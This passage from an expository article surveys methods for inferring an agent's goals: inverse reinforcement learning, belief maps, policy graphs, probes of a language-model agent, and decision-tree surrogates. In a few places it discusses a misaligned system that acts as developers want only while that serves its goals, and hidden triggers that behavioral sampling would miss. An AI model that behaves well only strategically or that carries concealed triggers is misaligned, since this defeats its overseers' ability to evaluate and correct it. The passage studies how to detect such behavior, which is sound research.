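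A system's behavioral objective is what it appears to be optimizing for. The online glossary for *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* formally defines it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for a reward, reversing the order of ordinary reinforcement learning. A network without any internal search can therefore have a behavioral objective but no mesa-objective.

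The formal definition of a behavioral objective is somewhat imprecise. A method for recovering a reward has to assume either that the agent acts perfectly or that it makes mistakes of some kind. It also needs a rule for choosing between rewards that fit the agent's behavior equally well, and two reasonable rules could give the same agent different behavioral objectives.

The gap between behavioral and internal objectives is a safety problem. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with misaligned goals could still act as its developers want whenever doing so serves those goals. A surrogate fitted to the system's behavior during such periods would reproduce only the good behavior.

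### Many rewards fit one policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward, according to reward function $R$, that one can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterward. The policy is optimal for $R$ if

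$$Q_R(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

If $R$ satisfies these inequalities, so does $R$ multiplied by any positive number, and so does the sum of any two reward functions that satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for every policy, since both sides are then zero. Mario Martin notes in lecture slides that the same is true of any constant reward. Ng and Russell identify this kind of degeneracy as a key issue for all three algorithms they derive.

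Even if constant rewards are excluded, several different rewards can explain the same behavior. Suppose a robot in a corridor always moves right until it reaches a charger at the end. It would do this if it got a point for reaching the charger or for touching the right-hand wall, if it lost a point for every step it spent away from the charger, or if the reward rose with each square to the right.

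A general method for making new rewards that fit is to assign each state a score $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. In the discounted total, each score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent's actions cannot change this term, so the same actions remain optimal, even though the new reward may include bonuses for visiting squares nowhere near the charger.

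An agent that sometimes varies its actions reveals more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents with entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for unpredictable choices. Such an agent takes better actions more often but still takes worse ones occasionally. If it chooses right three times as often as left, the values of the two actions differ by $\lambda \ln 3$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus. The frequencies therefore show how much better one action is, as well as which is better. But in a single environment, the reward function

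$$r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

fits the agent's behavior for any function $v$ whatsoever, which is the ambiguity from the recipe above. A tree that outputs only the network's most likely action loses even the information in the frequencies.

Even so, inferring a reward has an advantage over copying actions. Martin argues that a reward is a shorter description of behavior than a policy and generalizes better than behavior cloning. If the corridor robot seeks the charger, someone who knows this can predict its moves in a building it has never visited, where a list of corridor moves is useless. The prediction depends on picking the right reward from among those that fit the observed behavior.

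### Experiments in chosen environments

A researcher can rule out some of these rewards by changing the environment. If the researcher moves the charger to the left end of the corridor and the robot goes left, a reward for touching the right-hand wall no longer fits its behavior. Moving the coin in CoinRun distinguished two candidate goals in the same way. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes such experiments systematic by letting the observer choose the agent's environments.

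An observer with enough control over the environment can measure how much an agent values one outcome relative to another. Suppose a robot can end up at a charger, at a window or in a dead end. The observer builds a room with two doors. The left door always leads to the window, while the right door leads to the charger with probability $q$ and to the dead end otherwise. On a scale where the charger is worth 1 and the dead end 0, an optimal robot takes the right door whenever $q$ exceeds the value of the window. If the robot starts taking the right door once $q$ passes 0.4, the window is worth 0.4 to it.

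The choice of 1 and 0 is only a choice of units, because multiplying all three rewards by ten, or adding three to each, would not change which door is best. This remaining ambiguity does not affect predictions of choices of this kind.

A single environment usually isn't enough to identify the reward behind an agent's behavior, even if a person can interact with the agent in it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a method in which a human and an agent act together and the human helps resolve the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The paper argues that ambiguity remains because the method uses only one task, and proposes using several.

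Arghal and colleagues list the strong assumptions under which experiments like Amin and Singh's can identify an agent's goal. The agent must see the full state, choose optimally and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

A network trained on one game is also unlikely to generalize perfectly. If the corridor robot has never seen a room with two doors, it may choose a door because of the color of the floor. The observer would then compute a precise value for the window, but that value would have nothing to do with why the robot moved right in the corridor. So the experiments needed to separate the candidate rewards may put the network in situations where its behavior is no longer optimal for any of those rewards.

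### The outcome an agent expects

Even if we know exactly how much future reward an agent predicts, we cannot always tell which outcome it predicts. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove this for agents that learn action values. In their example, one action from the starting state leads to an upper state and the other leads to a lower state. Each of these states has two actions, which end the episode with a reward of 2 or 1. There is no discounting and no other reward.

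The best routes through the upper and lower states are each worth 2. After training, the starting state and both actions available there also have a value of 2. Someone who sees only that number cannot tell whether the agent expects to finish at the top or at the bottom. Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably reconstruct an agent's expected outcomes from its values after training.

The theorem applies only when several policies are equally good, so it is narrower than this conclusion suggests. If the lower route were worth 1.9, an observer who knew the rewards could infer from the starting value of 2 that the agent expected to take the upper route. Watching the agent would also show which route it takes, but not what it expected beforehand.

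The theorem also concerns only the values, not the agent's internal computations, which Yau and colleagues say they do not try to understand. A network could still produce the value 2 by first representing the upper route, and a probe or an intervention might detect this.

Their own remedy is to record the expected outcomes during training. Alongside each action value, the training program keeps a belief map $H$, which counts the future visits to each state and action that the value takes into account. When the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$ by taking action $a$, the program updates the map in the same way as the value:

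$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(1_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a') - H(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $1_{s,a}$ marks the current state and action, and $a'$ is the action with the highest value in $s'$. In the example, the map for going up comes to contain one visit to the upper state with its better action, and the map for going down one visit to the lower state with its better action. The two maps differ, but multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives 2 for both. Yau and colleagues prove that the maps and the values always match in this way if both start at zero. The proof does not cover deep networks, which start from random weights.

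Their blackjack example shows that what an agent expects can differ from what is likely to happen. They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games. In the state they examined, the dealer shows a 5 and the player's cards add up to 7. One more card can't take the player above 21, but later cards can. The poorly trained agent's belief map gave too much weight to going bust, which explains why it tended to stop drawing cards early. Simulating future games would show the likely outcomes but not this mistaken expectation.

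A belief map records which experiences shaped a value. The agent does not use the map to choose actions, so the map alone does not show that the agent's network represents the outcome when the agent acts. The map also can't help a researcher who has only the finished network and no record of its training.

### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Even a researcher who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its choices in a new situation, because they also depend on what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, with the goal of giving as many patients as possible a good outcome. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1.

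The example has five equally common types of patient. In the training data, treatment 0 works for two types and treatment 1 works for three, so the AI prefers treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use the AI on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The AI might have either of two models of how blood pressure affects the outcome. In the table, 1 is a good outcome and 0 a bad one, and each pair gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

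| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Outcomes in training | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models predict the same training data. But when blood pressure is fixed at 1, an AI with the first model prefers treatment 1, and an AI with the second prefers treatment 0. The models differ only on patients of types 2, 3 and 5. Those patients always had blood pressure 0 in training, so the data don't include their outcomes at blood pressure 1.

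Behavior can still rule out a choice in some cases. Suppose treatment $d$ fails for every patient whose blood pressure was not 1 in training, and treatment $d^*$ works for all of them. If $d$ still does better overall, then an AI whose model fits the data will never choose $d^*$. For two treatments and no other information about the patient, this condition is

$$P_d(Z=1, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(Z=1, Y=0) > 1,$$

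where $Z$ is blood pressure, $Y$ is the outcome and $P_d$ gives the probabilities in training under treatment $d$. In the example, the left side is 0.6 when $d$ is treatment 1 and 0.2 when $d$ is treatment 0, so an observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The condition fails here regardless of the outcomes in the training data, because only 40 percent of patients had a blood pressure of 1, so neither probability can exceed 0.4. If 90 percent of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 worked for 80 percent of them while treatment 0 failed for 70 percent, the left side would be 0.72 + 0.63, or 1.35. An observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. As with the earlier agreement bound, an observer's confidence about a new situation depends on how common such situations were in training.

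Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the AI in more environments tightens these limits, provided its beliefs are correct in each one. They also prove that if we know only that something about blood pressure will change, we cannot use the AI's behavior to rule out any choice.

These results assume that the AI chooses whatever its model says is best, that it has correct beliefs about each treatment's effects in the training environment, and that it is maximizing the outcome the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues relax all three assumptions. For example, the AI might be maximizing its own standard of health instead. If this standard has no known relation to the measured outcome, the observer cannot infer anything from the AI's behavior about which treatment it prefers in the new situation. If the AI's standard counts at least 90 percent of measured good outcomes as good, the observer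 can still put some limits on the AI's preferences, but they are looser.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually addresses the opposite problem, inferring the reward when the environment is known. With a trained network, both the goal and the beliefs may be unknown. If the medical AI chose treatment 0 for the new patients, it might be trying to help them using the second model, or it might be pursuing something else using the first. Richens and colleagues could recover a world model from behavior by giving an agent many goals to choose between, but an observer of the medical AI sees it pursue only one.

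Some claims about intentions are even harder to support from behavior. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the AI believes that a person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behavior is consistent with an AI that believes its decisions are fair in this sense, so behavior alone can never show that an AI intends to be unfair.

### Goals as a way to predict behavior

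A researcher could respond to these difficulties by adopting a less demanding definition of "goal". In *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so lets us predict what it will do. Bellot and colleagues use the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict how bears will respond to a changing climate without having to find the belief in the bear's brain.

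On this view, a fitted reward that predicts an agent's behavior well can justifiably be treated as the agent's goal, not as a poor substitute for the real one. Two different attributions can both be legitimate if both predict well. This explains why people readily and usefully attribute goals to chess programs without knowing how they work.

But Dennett's standard requires an attribution to predict behavior beyond the cases that suggested it. For the maze agent, "it wants the cheese" and "it wants to reach the top-right corner" both fit the training mazes, but each failed in many mazes where the cheese was elsewhere. A surrogate that matches a network only in its training states is therefore weak evidence for a goal, even if a goal is just a good way to predict behavior.

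Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, turn this kind of attribution into a calculation. Their surrogate, a policy graph, describes each situation with a few readable statements, such as "the player is holding soup". By watching the agent, they estimate how often it takes each action in each situation and what happens next. The observer then proposes desires, each of which consists of a set of situations and an action that the agent would want to take in them. The strength of the agent's intention to fulfill desire $d$ from situation $s$ is

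$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\, P(a_d \mid \text{last}(p)),$$

where $p$ is a path from $s$ to a situation in which the agent can fulfill the desire, and $a_d$ is the action that fulfills it. In other words, it is the probability that the agent will end up fulfilling the desire. If an agent has a 0.8 chance of bringing soup to the serving counter, and then serves it with probability 0.9, its intention is 0.72.

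The observer also sets a commitment threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, this agent counts as intending to serve the soup, but at 0.8 it doesn't. A lower threshold lets the observer explain more of the agent's behavior, but more of the explanations turn out to be wrong.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on agents that cook in the video game *Overcooked*. In one situation, an agent holding a dish beside a finished pot of soup had an intention of 0.82 to serve it. According to the graph, the agent would collect the soup, move right, move down and serve. In another kitchen, an agent of the same type never reached a situation in which it could serve soup or add an onion to a pot, so the graph could not explain its behavior using the proposed desires. The agent may have been doing nothing useful or pursuing something the observer had not listed.

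The intention score measures how likely an outcome is, which is not quite the same as whether the agent is pursuing it. An agent that wanders at random through a corridor with only one exit will almost certainly leave by that exit. If leaving is on the list of desires, the agent gets a high score because of the corridor's layout.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that desires are the observer's hypotheses. They also compare the agent's reward with the reward from acting on the graph's probabilities. They warn that if the graph's reward is higher, the graph may have captured a policy different from the agent's, which casts doubt on its explanations despite the higher reward.

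### Goals inside the agent, and doubts about both approaches

Other researchers hold that a goal must be something inside the agent that causes its behavior. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) likens this view to belief-desire-intention accounts in philosophy, in which a person's reason for acting is a cause of the action. On this view, it makes sense to worry about an agent that behaves well only while doing so serves another purpose. Two agents could act identically for years and still have different goals, and a researcher who found the difference inside them could predict when they would begin to act differently.

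On this view, the network's information about an object, such as the position of the cheese in the maze agent's channels, counts as an internally represented target only if it makes the agent head for whatever location it specifies, from different starting points and by different routes.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that both the behavioral and the internal approach rest on doubtful assumptions. They begin with a behavioral measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts an agent as pursuing a goal to the extent that its decisions can be predicted by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering and searching look the same. The measure already handles this case by assigning a score of zero to any goal the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether an agent can affect a goal may depend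 on how the researcher has modeled the situation.

Their argument about precision is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or store it for later. Further experiments can separate some of these possibilities, but each can be divided again. This counts against claims to have found an agent's one exact goal. It matters less when comparing two stated alternatives, such as the cheese and the corner, because an experiment can separate them.

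The internal approach also has difficulties. Different networks could pursue the same goal using different internal states, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Its internal states specify a color, but an observer could reasonably say it is looking for cheese.

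To test whether probes can detect goals, researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

This experiment supports a much narrower conclusion. Sorting data points into two groups is not much like pursuing an outcome, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure could be due to the type of classifier they used. Raw weights are also hard to interpret, because a network's hidden units can be listed in any order, so two networks with very different lists of weights may compute the same thing. Researchers studying the maze and Sokoban agents used activations and interventions instead, and this experiment tested neither.

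Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result always depends partly on the researcher's model of the agent. They recommend simulating agents in realistic settings and observing how their behavior develops. They accept that existing measures may still be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

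### A language-model agent tested both ways

Arghal and colleagues applied both approaches to the same agent. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The model could see the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move. Its goal came from the instructions, whereas the maze agent had learned its behavior from rewards in the mazes.

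The behavioral tests used grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model's moves were optimal 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest. With no obstacles, every move was optimal, but in the most maze-like grids only 66.6 percent were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seemed to respond to the task and not to a preferred direction or corner.

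More surprisingly, the model sometimes picked up a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of its attempts. Of its non-optimal moves, 75 percent were toward the key, but these made up only around 2 percent of all its moves because about 97 percent were optimal. In a different grid with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of attempts.

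Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is plausible, but the behavior does not show whether the model briefly pursued the key or mistakenly believed it needed the key. The medical AI's behavior could likewise reflect either a different goal or a different belief.

Looking inside the model could in principle help with this. The researchers trained probes to predict what each square contained from the model's activations just before it started reasoning. A nonlinear probe was right about 70 percent of the time, and up to 75.7 percent on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The probe tended to place the agent and the goal in several neighboring squares at once, but even on the largest grids, its best guess for each was less than two squares from the correct square on average.

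They then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent of its moves were optimal on that map. Among the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In open areas, two of the four moves often lead toward the goal, so a wrong move can fit an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, averaging about 87 percent across grid sizes, so the model must have used information about the grid that the probe missed.

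The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves from its activations. Their best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5 percent of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 percent using activations from before. Longer sequences were much harder to predict, and the decoder got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1 percent of the time, but that rate is easy to beat because a path often continues in the same direction for several squares.

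Interventions gave the weakest results. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different square. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all the layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model answered. The probes therefore show that the activations contain information about the goal's position, but not that the model uses it there to choose a move. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and describe the causal link as an open problem.

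## When surrogate evidence should count

Surrogate evidence supports a claim about an agent to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. So a researcher who reports that a tree agrees closely with a network should also ask how often a tree would agree this closely if the claim about the network were false.

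### Seeking the coin or running right

Suppose an agent plays a platform game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. It may have learned to seek the coin or just to run right. A researcher writes a short program that heads for the coin, and the program agrees with the agent in 99 percent of states from the training levels. The researcher decides that the program must agree with the agent in at least 95 percent of states to pass the next test, then moves the coin in some new levels. The probabilities in the table are invented.

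| Result | Probability if the agent seeks the coin | Probability if it runs right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent agreement on training levels | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Program passes with the coin moved | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Program fails with the coin moved | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |

Even 99.9 percent agreement on the training levels leaves the odds that the agent seeks the coin unchanged, because an agent that runs to the right also moves toward the coin there. Passing a test with the coin moved multiplies those odds by 4.5. If the researcher considered the two hypotheses equally probable beforehand, the probability that the agent seeks the coin rises from 50 to about 82 percent. If the researcher started at 10 percent, it rises only to 33 percent.

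The ratio depends on the design of the levels. Real CoinRun agents collected many displaced coins just because the coins lay along their path, so counting collected coins would separate the hypotheses poorly. Placing the coin on a ledge that the agent must turn back to reach would separate them better.

The claim can also be false in more than one way. Suppose that if the agent doesn't seek the coin, there is an 80 percent chance that it runs right and a 20 percent chance that it chases anything yellow. An agent that chases yellow things would pass as often as one that seeks coins. The probability of a pass if the claim is false is then

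$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.34,$$

and the ratio falls from 4.5 to about 2.6. More levels with yellow coins would not help to separate these two hypotheses. The researcher would have to change the coin's color or add other yellow objects.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing explanations of neural networks against explicit alternatives like these. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for testing many regions at once. The equivalent check for an explanation method is to run it on a network with random weights. In the paper's example, a probe used the activations of an untrained language model to predict, with some success, whether a film review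 was positive.

The same check can show when a high agreement figure is uninformative. If an untrained cart-pole network pushes right in 97 percent of states, a decision tree that always outputs "right" agrees with it 97 percent of the time. A similar figure for a trained network would not show that training had produced an interesting rule.

### Claims a surrogate can support

A surrogate that closely matches a network in a test is good evidence of what the network does in states like those tested. Suppose a decision tree matches a cart-pole network in 9,900 of 10,000 new states, drawn independently from ordinary episodes. This result would be extremely unlikely if the two disagreed in a tenth of such states. A researcher can therefore use the tree to predict the network's pushes in ordinary episodes.

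The claim must also concern something the surrogate predicts. Bewley and Lawry point out that a tree fitted only to actions cannot answer many reasonable questions about an agent's performance. They tested this with a simulated car on a straight road with a wall at each end, fitting trees to the car's actions, its expected future reward, the changes in its state, or a mixture of these. Each prediction was most accurate when they fitted the tree to that quantity alone. In parts of the road, the expected reward varied considerably while the action stayed the same, so a tree fitted only to actions could predict the car's next action there without capturing the differences in expected reward.

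If engineers remove the network and let the tree control the cart, the tree's rules become the mechanism, and the path through the tree fully explains how the controller selected an action. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the general case for using readable models this way. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, was as accurate. Rudin adds that anyone who keeps an opaque model and a separate explanation of it has two models to troubleshoot.

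Rudin argues that complex models often have little or no advantage in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful variables. The four numbers in cart-pole are such variables, and small trees do well there. On simulated robots and Atari games, however, Kohler and colleagues' distilled policies earned less reward than the networks, so replacing the networks with them would reduce performance. A deployed tree also explains only its own part of the system. If a separate neural network finds the ball on the screen and passes its coordinates to the tree, that network still needs an explanation.

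When a tree replaces the network in deployment, inspecting the tree can settle whether the controller represents a goal. A tree that only compares the pole's angular velocity with a threshold has no internal representation of an upright pole, though an observer may still find it useful to say that the controller is trying to keep the pole up. This doesn't show that the network it replaced also lacked such a representation.

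A surrogate can also show that an argument for planning is weak. Bastani and colleagues' three-node tree earned a perfect score on cart-pole, never dropping the pole, by reacting to the current state. A network's perfect score on that task is therefore not enough to show that it plans. The tree isn't evidence against planning either, since a tree can copy a planner.

Surrogates are often most useful as a source of hypotheses. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies. Researchers examined it with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a network's answers on altered copies of one input. LIME highlighted the snow in the background, which was correlated with wolves in the training photographs. This suggests that the classifier relied on snow, and one could test that hypothesis by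 showing it a husky in front of snow and seeing whether it answers "wolf".

LIME provides some of this evidence because it hides parts of an image and records how the network's output changes. Fitting a tree to recorded play doesn't change the agent's inputs, so hypotheses drawn from the tree need a separate test. For example, Grietzer and Turner edited mazes by hand to test whether path length affected the maze agent's choice, as the regression had suggested. Testing a hypothesis about the network's internals would require changing its activations.

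The data that suggested a hypothesis should not also count as a test of it. If a researcher tries 50 irrelevant variables, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of appearing to matter, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. Retesting on new levels would usually expose the mistake.

A surrogate that fails can also be informative. In another invented example, a large tree that receives only the ball's current position agrees with a network in 71 percent of new states. When the researcher adds the ball's previous position, agreement rises to 97 percent. The network's actions therefore almost certainly depend on more than the current position, either the previous position or something correlated with it, such as the ball's speed. As a control, the researcher can shuffle the added values among the states, which should remove the improvement.

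A surrogate may depend on a feature when the original model depends only on something correlated with it. Rudin discusses a linear model that the news organization ProPublica fitted to the outputs of COMPAS. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model that cannot represent the real effect of age could give weight to race to compensate.

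The same mistake is possible with an agent. Suppose a driving network brakes whenever the car is more than one meter from the center of its lane, on either side. A surrogate that can compare the car's position with only one threshold will miss the braking on one side. Adding a variable for whether a tire touches a painted line would improve its predictions, even if the network does not use the lines. With two thresholds on the car's position, the surrogate could predict the braking without the new variable. Researchers should check whether the variable still improves a more flexible surrogate's predictions before concluding that the network responds to it.

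### Claims a surrogate cannot support

A tree that has no branch for a hidden trigger is poor evidence that the network has no such trigger. Suppose an agent behaves differently when a certain pattern appears on the screen, and the pattern appears in one state in 100,000. If a researcher samples 10,000 independent states, there is about a 90 percent chance that none will contain the pattern. Finding nothing unusual therefore multiplies the odds against a trigger by only about 1.1. Multiplying them by 20 would take about 300,000 states. Sampling more states doesn't help if the pattern never occurs in the levels they come from.

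The tree may lack a branch for the trigger even when the data include it, because fitting programs often require a minimum number of examples at each endpoint. If the minimum is 50, a pattern that appeared three times would probably not get its own branch. Researchers should therefore examine the individual states in which the surrogate and the network disagree, as well as the fitted tree. A goal that an agent would pursue only in unfamiliar conditions could be missed in the same way.

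A tree also can't show which features a network represents, so assuming that the network encodes the tree's variables is a mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this type of error as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Closer agreement between the tree and the network on the same states doesn't correct it. Evidence from activations can help, though models built from activations may also be unfaithful proxies for the network.

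Claims about an agent's motive fail for a similar reason when different possible goals would lead to the same actions, as the shelf and the green lamp did for the warehouse robot.

### Explanations of why an agent acted

People often want to know why an agent took a particular action, and a surrogate can make an explanation easy to produce. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to explain a path through a distilled tree, and tested this method on simulated rescue agents with known strategies.

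In one situation, an engineer moves east whether it follows a search strategy, which explores before removing any rubble, or a rescue strategy, which removes rubble as soon as possible. The trees fitted to the two engineers still give different paths for this move, one testing mainly for unexplored rooms and the other for rubble. The paths differ because the data include other states where the strategies lead to different actions. The trees therefore provide evidence about the strategies that the single move does not.

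An expert checked 20 explanations for each type of situation. In ambiguous states, explanations based on the tree identified the correct strategy 90 percent of the time for both search and rescue agents. If these are the only possible strategies, an explanation that names the search strategy is at least nine times as likely for a search agent as for a rescue agent. The sample is small, so the true ratio could be much lower.

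Zhang and colleagues also asked the language model for explanations without telling it anything about the agent's past behavior. The model identified the correct strategy in 70 percent of ambiguous states for rescue agents but in none for search agents. It may have assumed that an agent in a rescue game was trying to rescue people. Someone who tested only rescue agents could mistake the 70 percent figure for evidence that the explanations reflect the agent's behavior.

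The tree helped less with other questions. In ambiguous states, the explanations correctly identified a search agent's particular goal only 35 percent of the time. When rescue agents were pursuing a short-term goal, the language model predicted their next action correctly 40 percent of the time with the tree and 75 percent with a record of states and actions.

A trained network is a harder case because nobody has a complete list of its possible strategies. Suppose a network learned to clear rubble only because rubble blocked its way to an exit. A decision tree might still test for rubble, and a language model might still generate the explanation that the agent wants to rescue victims. The language model would be just as likely to generate this explanation whether or not the network had learned anything about victims. It is safer to say that the agent usually removes visible rubble in states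 like this one, which others can check without knowing why the agent does this.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that combines a decision tree with a causal model to give longer explanations. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the system might explain that the agent is building a supply depot because this will enable it to build a barracks, where it can train soldiers. The researchers chose this form after 30 people wrote 240 explanations of agents' behavior, most of which mentioned a future action. In a later study with 90 participants, people predicted the agent's actions better and were more satisfied with this system than with two alternatives.

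Better predictions are evidence that the explanations describe behavior accurately. But the link between a supply depot and a barracks is a fact about the game, whatever the agent represents or pursues. A network could have learned to build depots early because doing so led to reward, without representing the barracks that would follow. The satisfaction scores measure people's reactions, so they don't show whether the network represents the barracks. One participant in the first study explained the agent's next move by starting from the goal of the game, destroying the enemy's base. An observer can get a goal from the rules this way without any evidence that the agent has it.

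### Can an inaccurate model explain a network?

Some critics object to explaining one model with another. Rudin writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, users may not know which 10 percent of cases it gets wrong. Even a model whose outputs nearly match the original's may use different features. Rudin therefore proposes calling these models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

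The exact trees described earlier are an exception because they match a network's output on every input, but they are usually too large to read. Rudin's point about features is stronger because it holds even when the surrogate and the network give the same outputs.

Fleisher restates the critics' case as an argument with three premises.

- The explanatory model computes a different function from the original.
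- It reproduces the original's outputs imperfectly.
- A model with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists often use models with both defects. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules never interact, but it helps explain how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Biologists use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealizations.

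Fleisher gives three signs that a distortion is a useful idealization. It makes the model simple enough to understand, marks factors that make no important difference, and focuses attention on the causal pattern of interest. He argues that LIME does all three when it reduces a complicated network to a few important inputs. He accepts that a model also needs independent support, such as successful predictions, and that current methods often lack it. Different methods can identify different inputs as important to the same decision.

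His argument shows that an inaccurate model can sometimes explain something. But the success of the ideal gas law is not evidence that molecules don't interact. Similarly, if a decision tree predicts a network's actions, that is not evidence that the network compares variables with thresholds. At most, the tree helps explain which changes in the situation would change the action.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a useful idealization from a deceptive one. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the Dutch model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometers, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. This simplification assigned too much blame to farms, and the modelers later removed it.

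Sullivan considers several tests for simple models that are meant to explain machine-learning models. One requires the simple model to give the same output as the original for every input. Another, which she calls elimination, checks whether the original's decision stays the same when the features that the simple model treats as irrelevant are removed. A probabilistic version requires only that a test succeed with a probability above a chosen threshold. Sullivan notes that matching outputs does not show which features mattered, and users usually want to know the reasons for a decision.

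In the earlier ball game, tree A agrees with the network in 99 percent of states but passes the elimination test in only half of the 10,000 states. The network responds to both the ball's position and its direction, while the tree ignores direction. If direction were irrelevant, reversing it would leave the network's move unchanged, but the move changes in the 5,000 states where the ball is on the left. Tree A therefore omits something important to the network's behavior, which the agreement figure does not reveal.

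Passing the elimination test would support the kind of explanation that Fleisher defends. It would not reveal the network's internal computation, because the test changes only inputs. A researcher could add the test to a standard agreement measurement whenever the environment allows these input changes.

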